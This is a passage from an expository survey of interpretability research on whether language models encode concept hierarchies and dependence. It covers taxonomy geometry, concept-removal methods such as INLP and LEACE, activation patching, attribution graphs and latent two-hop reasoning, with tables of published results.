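In one control, Park and colleagues replaced each category's parent, the next broader category in the taxonomy, with a random one, and the cosine moved far from zero. This doesn't answer the objection, because the six tokens behave the same way. If we wrongly treat "lant" as a kind of "rube", the cosine is −0.5. The control shows that the right angles depend on which words belong to which category, but not that the categories have to be meaningful.

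Park agrees with the critics that set inclusion produces orthogonality even with shuffled vectors, and replied with a better control. The researchers estimated each category's vector from a separate random 70% of its words, so the words used for "mammal" were no longer a subset of those used for "animal". With shuffled vectors, the cosine between the parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors then moved to around −0.2, about nine times the typical size for random vectors. With the real vectors, it stayed near zero.

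In the six-token example, if we estimate "blegg" from only a and b, and another kind of blegg from c, the two vectors have nothing in common and the orthogonality fails. In Gemma, a mammal word that the researchers left out when estimating "animal" must still extend about as far along the animal vector as the words they used. The remaining result is therefore that words of the same category resemble each other, which random vectors don't.

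Sibling categories give further evidence of this. In the two-dimensional example, the cosine between "mammal" and "bird" is 0.6 because both vectors contain the vector for "animal". Park and colleagues found that sibling categories in Gemma also have similar vectors, as a taxonomy would predict, but that these vectors were nearly orthogonal after shuffling.

Almost any four points in a high-dimensional space form the corners of a solid figure, or polytope. Park and colleagues observed this for the vectors for "mammal", "bird", "fish" and "reptile", but it isn't a discovery about those categories, since Golechha and colleagues got such figures from random ones. Park replies that the contribution was to give concept vectors a definite length, from which the figures follow naturally.

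The remaining structure is real, but a model could acquire it just by learning which words appear together, without any mechanism for handling categories. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds the same kind of hierarchy in Word2vec, the small network that Grindrod and colleagues used. The paper's conference version starts from the observation that words closer together in WordNet appear together more often. It proves that, under mild conditions, the main axes of variation among the word vectors then separate broad branches of the taxonomy before finer ones. Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors show this pattern as well.

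### Maps from each item to its parent

Park and colleagues' method covers only single-token words and the last step of the model. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked for hierarchies in the intermediate layers and used names of any length. They built trees for five domains: locations, research topics, persons, organizations and organisms. A typical chain runs from Osaka to Japan to Eastern Asia to Asia.

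Suppose a prompt asks where Osaka belongs. Let s be the activation at the last token of "Osaka" at an earlier layer, and o the average activation over the tokens of "Japan" at a later one. Sakata and colleagues approximate what the model does in between with a linear map,

o ≈ Ws + b.

The table of numbers W describes how a small change in each part of s would change each part of o, averaged over eight examples. Each domain and each depth of the tree has a separate map, so the map from cities to countries differs from the map from countries to regions. Running the map backwards from the activations for "Japan" shows what a city's activation would look like if its parent were Japan. Averaging the results and scaling to length 1 gives a concept vector for "part of Japan".

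The researchers tested the maps on branches they hadn't used for fitting. For locations, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. This is possible because the backward map starts from the model's activation for "Japan" and can be fitted without examples of Japanese cities.

They report accuracy and causality. Accuracy is the share of test items whose activation has its largest dot product with the correct parent's vector. Causality is the share of edits that succeed. To edit "Paris", for example, they subtract the vector for "part of France" and add the one for "part of Germany" at every layer. The edit succeeds if the model then gives "Germany" a higher probability than "France". The next table gives accuracy followed by causality on test items shared by all four models.

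| Model | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organizations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

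Sakata and colleagues compared their linear maps with two simpler methods. The first averages the activations of the items under each parent. The second is a support vector machine, a standard classifier. Because it can't predict categories missing from its training data, they let it train on part of the test data. The linear maps still did better than both methods in every domain for Llama 3.1 8B. This comparison used that model's own, larger set of test items.

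| Method | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organizations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.41 / 0.42 | 0.29 / 0.05 | 0.47 / 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.07 | 0.44 / 0.18 |
| Support vector machine | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.63 / 0.32 | 0.72 / 0.35 | 0.55 / 0.28 |
| Linear maps | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.35 | 0.89 / 0.65 | 0.93 / 0.57 | 0.72 / 0.57 |

On Qwen3 14B, however, plain averaging slightly beat the maps on causality for locations and organisms. These results come from a multiple-choice prompt. With simple sentences of the form "X is a Y", causality in Qwen3 14B rose from 0.28 to 0.78 for persons and from 0.12 to 0.47 for organisms. Much of the model's low causality therefore seems to come from the prompt, which casts doubt on Sakata and colleagues' suggestion that the model may not encode the relevant information linearly.

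Scores peaked when the researchers limited the backward map to about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have between 3,072 and 5,120. These dimensions differ between domains. When the researchers applied a map fitted on one domain to another, accuracy often stayed fairly high but causality fell sharply, in some cases almost to zero. A researcher who plans to remove a concept should therefore choose its direction by the effect of editing along it rather than by how accurately the concept can be read from it.

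Sakata and colleagues also argue that the hierarchies have a similar shape in all five domains. They measured how far apart the clouds of concept vectors were in shape, and the distance averaged 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and nouns from ordinary text. But they passed the hierarchical vectors through the backward map and averaged them, whereas they took the nouns' activations directly from the model. This difference in processing could account for some of the similarity between the hierarchical domains. Running the same procedure with randomly assigned parents would show how much.

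### When one depth is right and the next is wrong

For Llama 3.1 8B, the concept vectors correctly placed Dolphin under Cetacea, the group that contains whales and dolphins, but at the next depth they gave Fish instead of Mammal. For Leping, a city in China, they incorrectly gave India as the country, then correctly gave Eastern Asia and Asia. The resulting chain is inconsistent, since India isn't in Eastern Asia.

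The model can probably classify dolphins as mammals, even though the concept vectors place them with fish. Sakata and colleagues tested only relations that the model had got right in a multiple-choice test, so it had presumably picked Mammal, though a few correct answers may have been lucky guesses. The concept vectors are much cruder than the model because they use a linear map fitted to eight examples and the activation at one layer, while the model can use all its layers and the rest of the prompt. Dolphins swim and have fins, and the activation at that layer may reflect this more strongly than their biological class.

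The contradictions are possible because each depth has its own map, and the choice at one depth doesn't constrain the choice at the next. Sakata and colleagues don't specify whether the second step reads the activation for "dolphin" or for "Cetacea". If it reads "dolphin", the same activation was mapped to a narrow category and to a broad one that excludes it. If it reads "Cetacea", the second step misclassified Cetacea itself, and getting the first step right didn't help with the second.

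Researchers should therefore report accuracy at each depth and the share of chains that are correct at every depth. If accuracy is 80% at each of two depths, anywhere from 60% to 80% of the chains could be entirely correct. Averaging over depths also hides how hard each choice was, because choosing among a handful of continents is easier than choosing among well over a hundred countries.

### Why a taxonomy is not an order of dependence

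Encoding that mammals are a kind of animal doesn't make "mammal" depend on "animal" for its meaning. Sakata and colleagues' maps work at least as well for facts nobody would put in a definition. In all four models, they were more accurate for persons than for organisms, and the persons domain includes facts such as Lionel Messi being a soccer player. But Messi could have become an accountant, and "Messi" would still have referred to him. In the locations domain, the relation is "is part of" rather than "is a kind of", as with Osaka and Japan.

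Park and colleagues' geometry fits two opposite accounts of how "mammal" and "animal" depend on each other. The vector for "mammal" equals the vector for "animal" plus another vector, so the model could be building "mammal" on "animal". But in the two-dimensional example, the vector for "animal" is also the midpoint between "mammal" and "bird", so the model could instead be forming "animal" by averaging the kinds of animal it has learned about.

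Right angles between concept vectors also don't show that the concepts are independent. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) describes simulations in which the researchers chose which concepts were statistically dependent on each other. Given enough dimensions, the simplified model tended to learn nearly orthogonal vectors whether the concepts were dependent or not.

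Sakata and colleagues' edits are a partial test of dependence. After they moved Hank Aaron from "baseball player" to "soccer player", the model gave the new answer. But they scored only that answer, and didn't test whether the model would still say he was famous for hitting home runs.

To test whether "mammal" depends on "animal", a researcher could remove the animal component from the activations for words such as "dog" and "whale", then ask questions about mammals that don't mention animals, such as whether a whale feeds its young on milk. They could also remove what distinguishes mammals from other animals and ask general questions about animals. If the first removal impaired the model's answers much more than a matched control did, and the second did not, that would be evidence that "mammal" depends on "animal" and not the reverse. The researcher would have to intervene at an intermediate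 layer, so that later layers could still use the altered activations. Park and colleagues' vectors can't be reused there directly, because their whitening method works only for the final layer.

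## Removing one concept and measuring the damage to others

If "apple" depends on "fruit" in a language model, removing "fruit" should harm the model's answers about apples more than removing an unrelated concept equally strongly. Removing "apple" should do much less harm to its answers about fruit. An experiment to test this has six steps.

1. Test the model on both concepts, and drop the pair if it does badly on either.
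2. Remove the base concept, "fruit", from the activations.
3. Check that "fruit" has gone. A newly trained probe shouldn't find it, and the model should fail questions about it.
4. Ask the model the questions about apples, leaving out any that mention fruit.
5. Undo the removal, carry out a matched control of the same strength, and ask the same questions again.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with "apple" and "fruit" swapped.

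The scores are this pair's two entries in the dependence matrix. They don't explain how the model gets from one concept to the other. Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that ablation can show whether a model uses a concept, but not how.

### How to remove a concept

The simplest method takes away whatever a probe detects. If v is the probe's direction for "fruit", scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces each activation h with

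h′ = h − (h·v)v.

For example, if h is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then h·v = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6). Now h′·v = 0, so this probe no longer detects anything. But a second probe, trained on the altered activations, may find "fruit" along another direction. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore keeps training new probes and removing their directions until a new probe does no better than guessing.

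*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether BERT, a model that fills in missing words, uses information about relative clauses to choose the right verb form. In "the book that the critics admire is long", the verb "is" must agree with "book" and not with "critics", so it helps to know where the relative clause ends. They used INLP to find the directions that carry this information and altered the activations along them. BERT's choice of verb changed as linguistic theory predicts, which is evidence that it uses the information for agreement.

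INLP's weakness is that each round also removes anything else that lies along the same direction. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) used INLP to try to remove the distinction between 18 parts of speech from BERT. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. Their own method, LEACE, removed 17 dimensions.

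LEACE relies on a theorem. No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if the average activation is the same for every class, and this is the only case in which none can. (Here "better" refers to the errors that classifiers minimise in training.) So it is enough to make the averages equal. For a yes-or-no concept such as "fruit", the LEACE formula simplifies to

h′ = h − a(h)δ,

where δ is the difference between the average "fruit" activation and the average of the rest, and a(h) is an estimate of how much of that difference h contains, compared with a typical activation. The estimate gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot for other reasons. Suppose δ is (1, 1), and the two numbers in the activation are uncorrelated with variances of 1 and 4. Removing everything along δ changes the activations by an average squared distance of 2.5. LEACE relies more on the first, steadier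 number, and the average falls to 1.6. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear method can equalise the averages with a smaller change.

But making the averages equal doesn't remove information that takes another form. Suppose "fruit" activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), equally often, and all others are (1, −1) or (−1, 1), also equally often. Both averages are (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. Yet multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for fruit and −1 for everything else, and later layers may be able to compute something similar.

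In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured how much information about a concept remains after LEACE, using the model's own predictions instead of a probe. They tested concepts such as whether the next verb should be singular or plural. LEACE removed 64% of the information about a concept on average. It removed 78% for singular and plural in GPT-2, and 57% for grammatical gender in a French model. They can't tell whether the rest remained because the models encode it non-linearly or because other features are correlated with the concept.

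They illustrate the second possibility with an imaginary model that uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. The choice of verb then reveals its number, so removing all the information about number would also remove the choice of verb. A researcher who removes "fruit" has the same problem with related concepts such as "orchard" and "juicy". Keeping them leaves the model with clues about fruit, but removing them makes the intervention much broader than intended.

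With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher can set the "fruit" feature to zero. Part of the concept may remain in narrower features because of absorption, and more may remain in the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Removing a group of related features can help. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed features for the country named in a question and amplified features for another country, to make the model answer about the other country instead. They succeeded 96% of the time with groups of features, but 83% with only the most influential feature for each country.

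### Lovering and Pavlick's invented classes

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) tried removal on invented concepts, using pictures. They defined 18 classes, with names such as "dax" and "blick", that each combine a layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), a shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and an edge (clean or fuzzy). A dax, for example, is a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. Each class therefore depends by definition on three of these eight simple concepts.

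Lovering and Pavlick tested five image encoders, networks that turn a picture into an activation. Three had already learned from other images: a residual network trained on the ImageNet collection, and a residual network and a vision transformer from CLIP, a system trained on captioned pictures. The other two, a residual network and a small convolutional network, started from random parameters and learned only from the study's images, 1,000 per class. A linear probe detected each simple concept, and a separate linear classifier named the class. They used a single round of INLP to remove all the layouts together, all the shapes together, or all the edges together. They counted accuracy above 75% as high, a threshold they call arbitrary. Guessing gives 33% for layout and shape, and 50% for edges.

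| Test | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The classifier's answer depends on the features that define the class | About 98% correct |
| Types | A probe trained to detect "vertical" in some classes also detects it in others | About 75% after training on one class per concept, higher after training on more |
| Modularity | After the removal of layout, probes can't detect layout but still detect shape and edges | Mostly passed |
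| Causality | After the removal of layout, the classifier confuses classes that differ in layout but not others | Failed by all five encoders |

The grounding test was harder when colour was misleading. When 99% of the daxes in training were red, and the other classes were tied to colours in the same way, the pretrained encoders still named about 75% of new pictures correctly after the colours stopped matching the classes, compared with 5.6% for guessing. In the modularity test, training the probes on only one class per concept gave less consistent results, and removing "vertical" sometimes damaged "oval" too.

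Only the causality test bears on dependence. After Lovering and Pavlick removed layout, the classifier still named classes with the right layout far more often than chance, even though the probes could no longer detect layout. More rounds of INLP made the classifier worse at everything, including the properties Lovering and Pavlick meant to keep.

They suggest that an encoder may represent "dax" as a single unit, in addition to "horizontal" and "oval", and that the classifier uses only the "dax" unit. This would resemble a model that processes "chase" without activating "catch". They also acknowledge that the removal may have failed.

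Two details make it likely that the removal failed. First, one round of INLP removes only the most obvious directions, and even 20 rounds weren't enough to remove parts of speech from BERT. Second, the probes' accuracy on layout in the CLIP vision transformer sometimes fell far below chance. A probe with no information about layout would score close to chance, so the activations probably still varied with layout.

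A more thorough removal would create a different problem. LEACE removes the information that linear classifiers can use, and the classifier that names the classes is linear, so it would almost inevitably lose access to information about layout. Passing the test would then show only that the removal had worked. A better test would remove the concept at an earlier layer and let the encoder's later layers process what remains.

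Lovering and Pavlick also tested whether the encoders build "dax" from simple concepts, layer by layer. If so, the simple concepts should appear first, and mistakes about them should explain mistakes about the class. If probes for layout, shape and edges are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the class should be right about 73% of the time. Overall accuracy roughly matched this prediction. But on individual pictures, the probes and the class classifier made different mistakes until the final layer, except perhaps in the CLIP vision transformer. Lovering and Pavlick call this inconclusive, because if a layer doesn't yet distinguish ovals from rectangles, the probes and the classifier may both be right or wrong by chance, so their mistakes needn't match.

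### Removals from language models

Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove the concept of part of speech at every layer of seven language models. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table gives the average prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column is the error from predicting each token from its overall frequency alone.

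| Model | No removal | Random directions | Parts of speech | Frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

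The models clearly rely on the directions that carry parts of speech, but it is less clear how much of the damage comes from losing parts of speech. After the removal, three of the Pythia models predicted words worse than word frequency alone would, though a model that had lost only its grammar should still favor common words. Random directions are also a weak control. Removing another real distinction with 18 categories, such as the topic of the text, would be a stricter one. The measured damage also depends on the removal method. An older method, SAL, raised LLaMA 7B's error to 3.24, more than doubling the apparent effect.

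A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that a model can use a concept even when it performs almost as well without it. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's activations for short biographies, then had a classifier predict each person's profession. Its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, but the typical gap between how often it correctly predicted women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Gender had therefore affected the predictions, but a dependence score based on accuracy would not show this.

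Deng and colleagues removed narrower concepts from Gemma-2-2B. They looked for groups of autoencoder features that rose and fell together across neighbouring network layers, excluding features that fire on more than 1% of tokens. When asked for the capital of China, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the "China" features, its top answers were "Madrid" (39%), "Warsaw" (10%) and "Rome" (9.5%). Without the "capital" features, they were "the" (12%), "China" (6.7%) and "Beijing" (6.4%). The model could therefore still name capitals without the "China" features and produce words connected with China without the "capital" features.

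Deng and colleagues' removals changed the answers in the expected way, unlike Lovering and Pavlick's. But "China" and "capital" are two parts of a question, and neither is a plausible base concept for the other. Deng and colleagues also tested how much each removal affected other tasks. The verb task asked for things like past tenses and synonyms.

| Features removed | Accuracy on country facts | Accuracy on translation | Accuracy on verbs |
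|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Translation | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Verbs | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

(Where the removal and the test come from the same task, the figures leave out questions about the removed items.) The verb features are probably less specific, as Deng and colleagues conclude, so removing them does general damage. Reading the table as a dependence matrix would instead suggest that knowing capitals depends on knowing past tenses, and not the reverse. Testing in both directions doesn't catch this error, because one removal can be more destructive than the other. A size-matched control for each removal would catch it.

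They also tried questions about the class, order and family of 26 animals, but left these out of the main results because the model didn't answer them accurately. For a given animal, the features involved in naming its class were generally a subset of those for its order, which were a subset of those for its family. One might expect this if narrower categories build on broader ones. To test whether they do, researchers would need a model that answers the questions accurately, and would have to remove the shared features and the additional ones separately.

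### Designing the controls

Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, give a good example of how to set conditions that a removal must meet. They asked whether models have features that detect ungrammatical sentences and make them less likely. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, covering 13 grammatical phenomena, and picked the autoencoder features that fired more strongly on the ungrammatical versions. Removing real detectors should meet three conditions in the same network layer:

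- Ungrammatical sentences become more likely, and by more than after the control.
- Grammatical sentences stay about as likely as before, and as after the control.
- The removal favours ungrammatical sentences over grammatical ones by more than the control does.

The control removed an equal number of random features, chosen from those whose average activity differed between the two versions. This control is stricter than removing random directions, because the model at least uses these features on the sentences in question.

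Across six models and 13 phenomena, the first condition held with statistical significance in 59 of 78 cases. All three conditions held in only one case, in GPT-2. Subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 shows why the first condition isn't enough. Removing the candidate features raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26, while the control lowered it by 0.02. But the removal also raised the log-likelihood of grammatical sentences by 0.23, so the features were barely specific to grammar.

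The third condition is stricter than it sounds, because Hardy and Padó's formula requires the ungrammatical sentence to be likelier on average than the grammatical one after the removal. For agreement between determiners and nouns ("these apples"), the removal raised the likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.19 and of grammatical ones by 0.05, but the case failed because the grammatical sentences remained likelier. Comparing the two increases would have been a fairer test.

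The same design can test whether "apple" depends on "fruit". If it does, removing "fruit" should harm "apple" more than the control does, harm "mortgage" about as much as the control does, and harm "apple" more than it harms "mortgage". The control should move the activations by the same average distance as the real removal. When comparing the harm to "mortgage", the researcher should decide in advance how large a difference is negligible, because with enough questions even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

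A researcher can also remove part of a broad concept. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses LEACE to test whether models rely on phrase structure when they translate new kinds of sentences. Its experiments include removing all phrase structure and removing only the part that concerns one construction. Likewise, removing only "grows on a plant" from "fruit" might show whether "apple" depends on that part of "fruit".

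### What remains of "red" without "colour"

Fodor's objection to treating "colour" as a part of "red" also affects how to interpret a successful removal. Removing "unmarried" from "bachelor" leaves "man", which is a concept in its own right. The residuum problem is that removing "colour" from "red" seems to leave nothing intelligible.

Subtracting a concept's direction from a model's activations generally leaves a remainder, whether or not that remainder means anything. Suppose the activation for "red" is (2, 1), the one for "blue" is (2, −1), and the direction for "colour" is (1, 0). Removing "colour" leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which still differ. The researcher has to test what the model can do with that difference, for example by asking it whether a ripe tomato looks more like a fire engine or a clear sky.

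Removing "unmarried" from "bachelor" leaves something intelligible, so we can predict precisely what the model should lose. It should no longer infer that a bachelor has no mother-in-law, but it should still infer that he can be somebody's brother. Lovering and Pavlick's modularity test makes the same kind of prediction, since a dax without its layout is still made of ovals with clean edges. We can't make such a prediction for "red", because nothing intelligible is left once "colour" is removed. If the model then fails every question about red things, "red" may depend on "colour", or the removal may have left an activation that later layers can't process.

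If removing "colour" ruined the model's use of "red", but removing "red" didn't ruin its use of "colour", that would support the claim that using "red" requires "colour". A molecularist needs only that claim. The result wouldn't show that "red" contains "colour", because the model could have formed the broader concept from the narrower ones, as with "mammal" and "animal", and losing one example needn't damage a generalisation.

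### Errors and their signs

| Error | Effect on the result | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| General damage | False dependence | Unrelated concepts suffer as well |
| Backup copies of the concept | Hidden dependence | The model still answers questions about the removed concept |
| Non-linear remnants | Hidden dependence | Linear probes fail, but a small neural network trained on the same activations finds the concept |
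| Unfamiliar activations | False dependence | The model does worse than guessing or produces nonsense |

A model may still recover a removed concept from elsewhere in the text. After Deng and colleagues removed the "currency" features, the model still gave "Yuan" a probability of 59% as China's currency, down from 80%. The prompt began with three examples, such as the currency of Peru, which may have been enough to indicate what kind of answer to give. Later layers can also restore a concept from earlier words. Removing the concept at every layer helps, but each removal changes the next layer's input. Belrose and colleagues therefore fit and apply LEACE at each layer before fitting it to the next. They report that applying INLP to many layers reduces the output to gibberish.

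A removal can also stop some prompts from producing a concept while others still do. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested six methods for making image generators forget a concept. After they tried to remove a broad category such as "vehicle", prompts for narrower ones such as "car" still produced the broad category in more than 80% of cases. The removal had failed, so this result isn't evidence that "car" doesn't depend on "vehicle". Step 3 therefore needs questions that don't use the concept's name. The removals also harmed concepts that should have survived. The share of images that correctly showed them fell from about 92% to between 53% and 67%, and the concepts most similar to the removed one were harmed most. Similarity alone can look like dependence, so the list of pairs should include similar concepts that don't depend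 on each other, such as "salt" and "pepper".

Non-linear traces of a concept are hard to remove. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no method can remove every trace without destroying other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data arose. If a small neural network can still detect "fruit" after the removal, an undamaged "apple" is not evidence that "apple" is independent of "fruit". If the network can't detect "fruit", the case for independence is stronger, though a larger network might still detect it.

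Removing a concept can create unfamiliar activations, with combinations that no text produces, such as "red" with no trace of "colour". When Deng and colleagues removed some features and amplified others in the verb task, the model sometimes favoured "AddTagHelper", a term from computer code. One precaution is to replace the concept's value with its average instead of zero. If h·v normally lies between 3 and 7, replacing it with 5 keeps it within the usual range, while zero is far outside. LEACE does this automatically, because it subtracts only the difference from the average. Another precaution is to take the value from a real sentence about something else. If "apple" fails when the researcher sets "fruit" to zero but still works with both replacements, the failure probably came from the unfamiliar activation and not from the loss of "fruit".

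## Tracing which concept is computed from which

A language model given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" will probably continue with "Austin". If removing "Texas" from its activations prevents this, the model uses "Texas" to answer, but the removal doesn't show how. The model may first infer that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas. Or it may link "Dallas" directly to "Austin", while "Texas" only makes Texan cities in general more likely. To tell these apart, researchers replace activations instead of removing them and check which explanation fits the resulting answer.

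### Swapping activations between inputs

Activation swapping, or activation patching, copies an activation from the model's processing of one text into its processing of another. For the Dallas question, this takes four steps.

1. Run the model on the Dallas prompt and check that it answers "Austin".
2. Run it on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Check that it answers "Sacramento", and record the activation for "Oakland" at one network layer, say layer 10.
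3. Run the Dallas prompt again, but after layer 10 replace the activation for "Dallas" with the recorded one.
4. Let the remaining network layers finish, and read the answer.

If the model now answers "Sacramento", that activation carried the information that decides the answer. If it still answers "Austin", the information may have moved from "Dallas" to later tokens before layer 10, so the researcher should repeat the swap at other layers.

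A successful swap doesn't yet show that the model went through the state. The recorded activation may still carry "Oakland" itself, and the later layers could have gone from there straight to "Sacramento". It is better to swap only the part that concerns the state. Suppose v is a direction of length 1 that separates California from Texas. The researcher changes the Dallas activation h to

h′ = h + (s·v − h·v)v,

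where s is an activation from another text. If h is (2, 1), s is (1, 8) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then h·v = 2 and s·v = 7, so h′ = (2, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 5). The new activation matches s along v and is otherwise the same as before. If s comes from a text that mentions California but none of its cities, "Oakland" can't explain an answer of "Sacramento".

### Testing a causal diagram

*Causal Abstraction* describes a general way to work out in advance what a swap should do. The researcher draws the proposed route as a causal diagram, with variables and a rule for computing each one from the others. In this example, the variables are the city, the state and the answer, and the rules are to look up the city's state and then that state's capital. The researcher leaves the city as Dallas but sets the state to California, the value it would have for Oakland. The diagram then gives "Sacramento",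 and the corresponding swap in the network should give the same answer. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the diagram and the network give the same answer.

In a rival diagram, a single arrow runs from the city to the answer, so swapping the state should not change the answer. The two diagrams lead to different predictions for a swap between Dallas and Oakland, but to the same prediction for Dallas and Houston, which are both in Texas. If 20 of 100 swaps are between cities in the same state, a network that didn't use the state would still match the two-step diagram 20% of the time.

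A model can also use both routes at once. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) uses causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a change into the part that passes through an intermediate variable (the indirect effect) and the rest (the direct effect). The researcher measures the indirect effect by changing only the state to California, and the direct effect by changing the city to Oakland while holding the state at Texas. If the model still answers "Austin" in the second case, the city affects the answer only through the state.

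The diagram is informative only if it is much simpler than the network. *Causal Abstraction* counts one variable as depending on another if changing only the second can change the first. By that definition, nearly every number in a late layer depends on many numbers in earlier layers, whatever the model has learned, so a diagram of the raw numbers would look like holism. An order among concepts can appear only after the researcher groups those numbers into a few variables, and the swaps test whether the grouping is accurate.

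### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the Dallas question. They derived a diagram, which they call an attribution graph, from the model's activity rather than proposing one first.

Each network layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for the MLPs that has 30 million features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. For each prompt, they ran this substitute with the real model's attention patterns and added error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce. In the resulting graph, nodes represent active features, and arrows represent the effect of one feature on another. The researchers dropped the parts of the graph with little influence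 on the answer and grouped the remaining features by hand under labels such as "Texas".

In the simplified graph, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features. Features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which makes names of capitals more likely as the next word. The "Texas" features and the "say a capital" group then both promote "Austin".

Because the graph describes the substitute model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by suppressing features in the real model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly changed "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

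They then ran the Oakland prompt to find the features for "California". In the Dallas prompt, they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", and the model answered "Sacramento". The replacements that had to be activated more strongly to change the answer were places that aren't US states.

This is good evidence that the model can get from the state to the capital, but weaker evidence about how much the state normally contributes, because Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value, which is more drastic than removing them. The graph also has direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin". They conclude that the model uses the two-step route and a direct route in parallel, and they found such parallel routes in almost every prompt they examined.

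They report that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from these successes. Even in these cases, they estimate that they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graph takes the attention patterns as given and includes error terms that nobody can interpret. A chain of arrows in the graph may not exist in the real model. Some of the confirmation is also automatic. The intervention holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer must match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

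The labels are simplifications too. One of the "Texas" features responds to text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with where Dallas is.

### How often models take both steps

Researchers call questions like the one about Dallas two-hop questions, and they call the intermediate item, here "Texas", the bridge. They study whether models can answer such questions without writing the bridge down.

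In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested whether three sizes of LLaMA-2 complete prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" in two steps, first identifying the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recalling his mother. They tested each step separately, using 45,595 prompts. To test the first step, they replaced part of the description, for example by naming the song "Thriller" instead. In about 70% of cases, the activations pointed more strongly to the intermediate entity (here, Stevie Wonder) with the original description than with the replacement. To test the second step, they strengthened this signal. In about 60% of cases, the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes when the prompt names the intermediate entity directly.

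The two effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. But two unrelated effects that occur 70% and 60% of the time would occur together 42% of the time, so the average is little evidence that taking the first step leads the model to take the second. The results varied greatly between types of question, and for up to 23% of the types, both effects occurred in more than 80% of cases.

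In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the bridge with Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a second prompt designed to make the model describe it in words. They compared two-hop questions the models answered correctly with others the models got wrong even though they could answer correctly about each fact separately. The table gives the share of questions for which they could read the bridge at the end of the first hop, such as after "the performer of Imagine". The last column gives the share of wrong answers they could correct by changing the activation there.

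| Model | Bridge readable, right answers | Bridge readable, wrong answers | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 41% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 32% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 39% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 57% |
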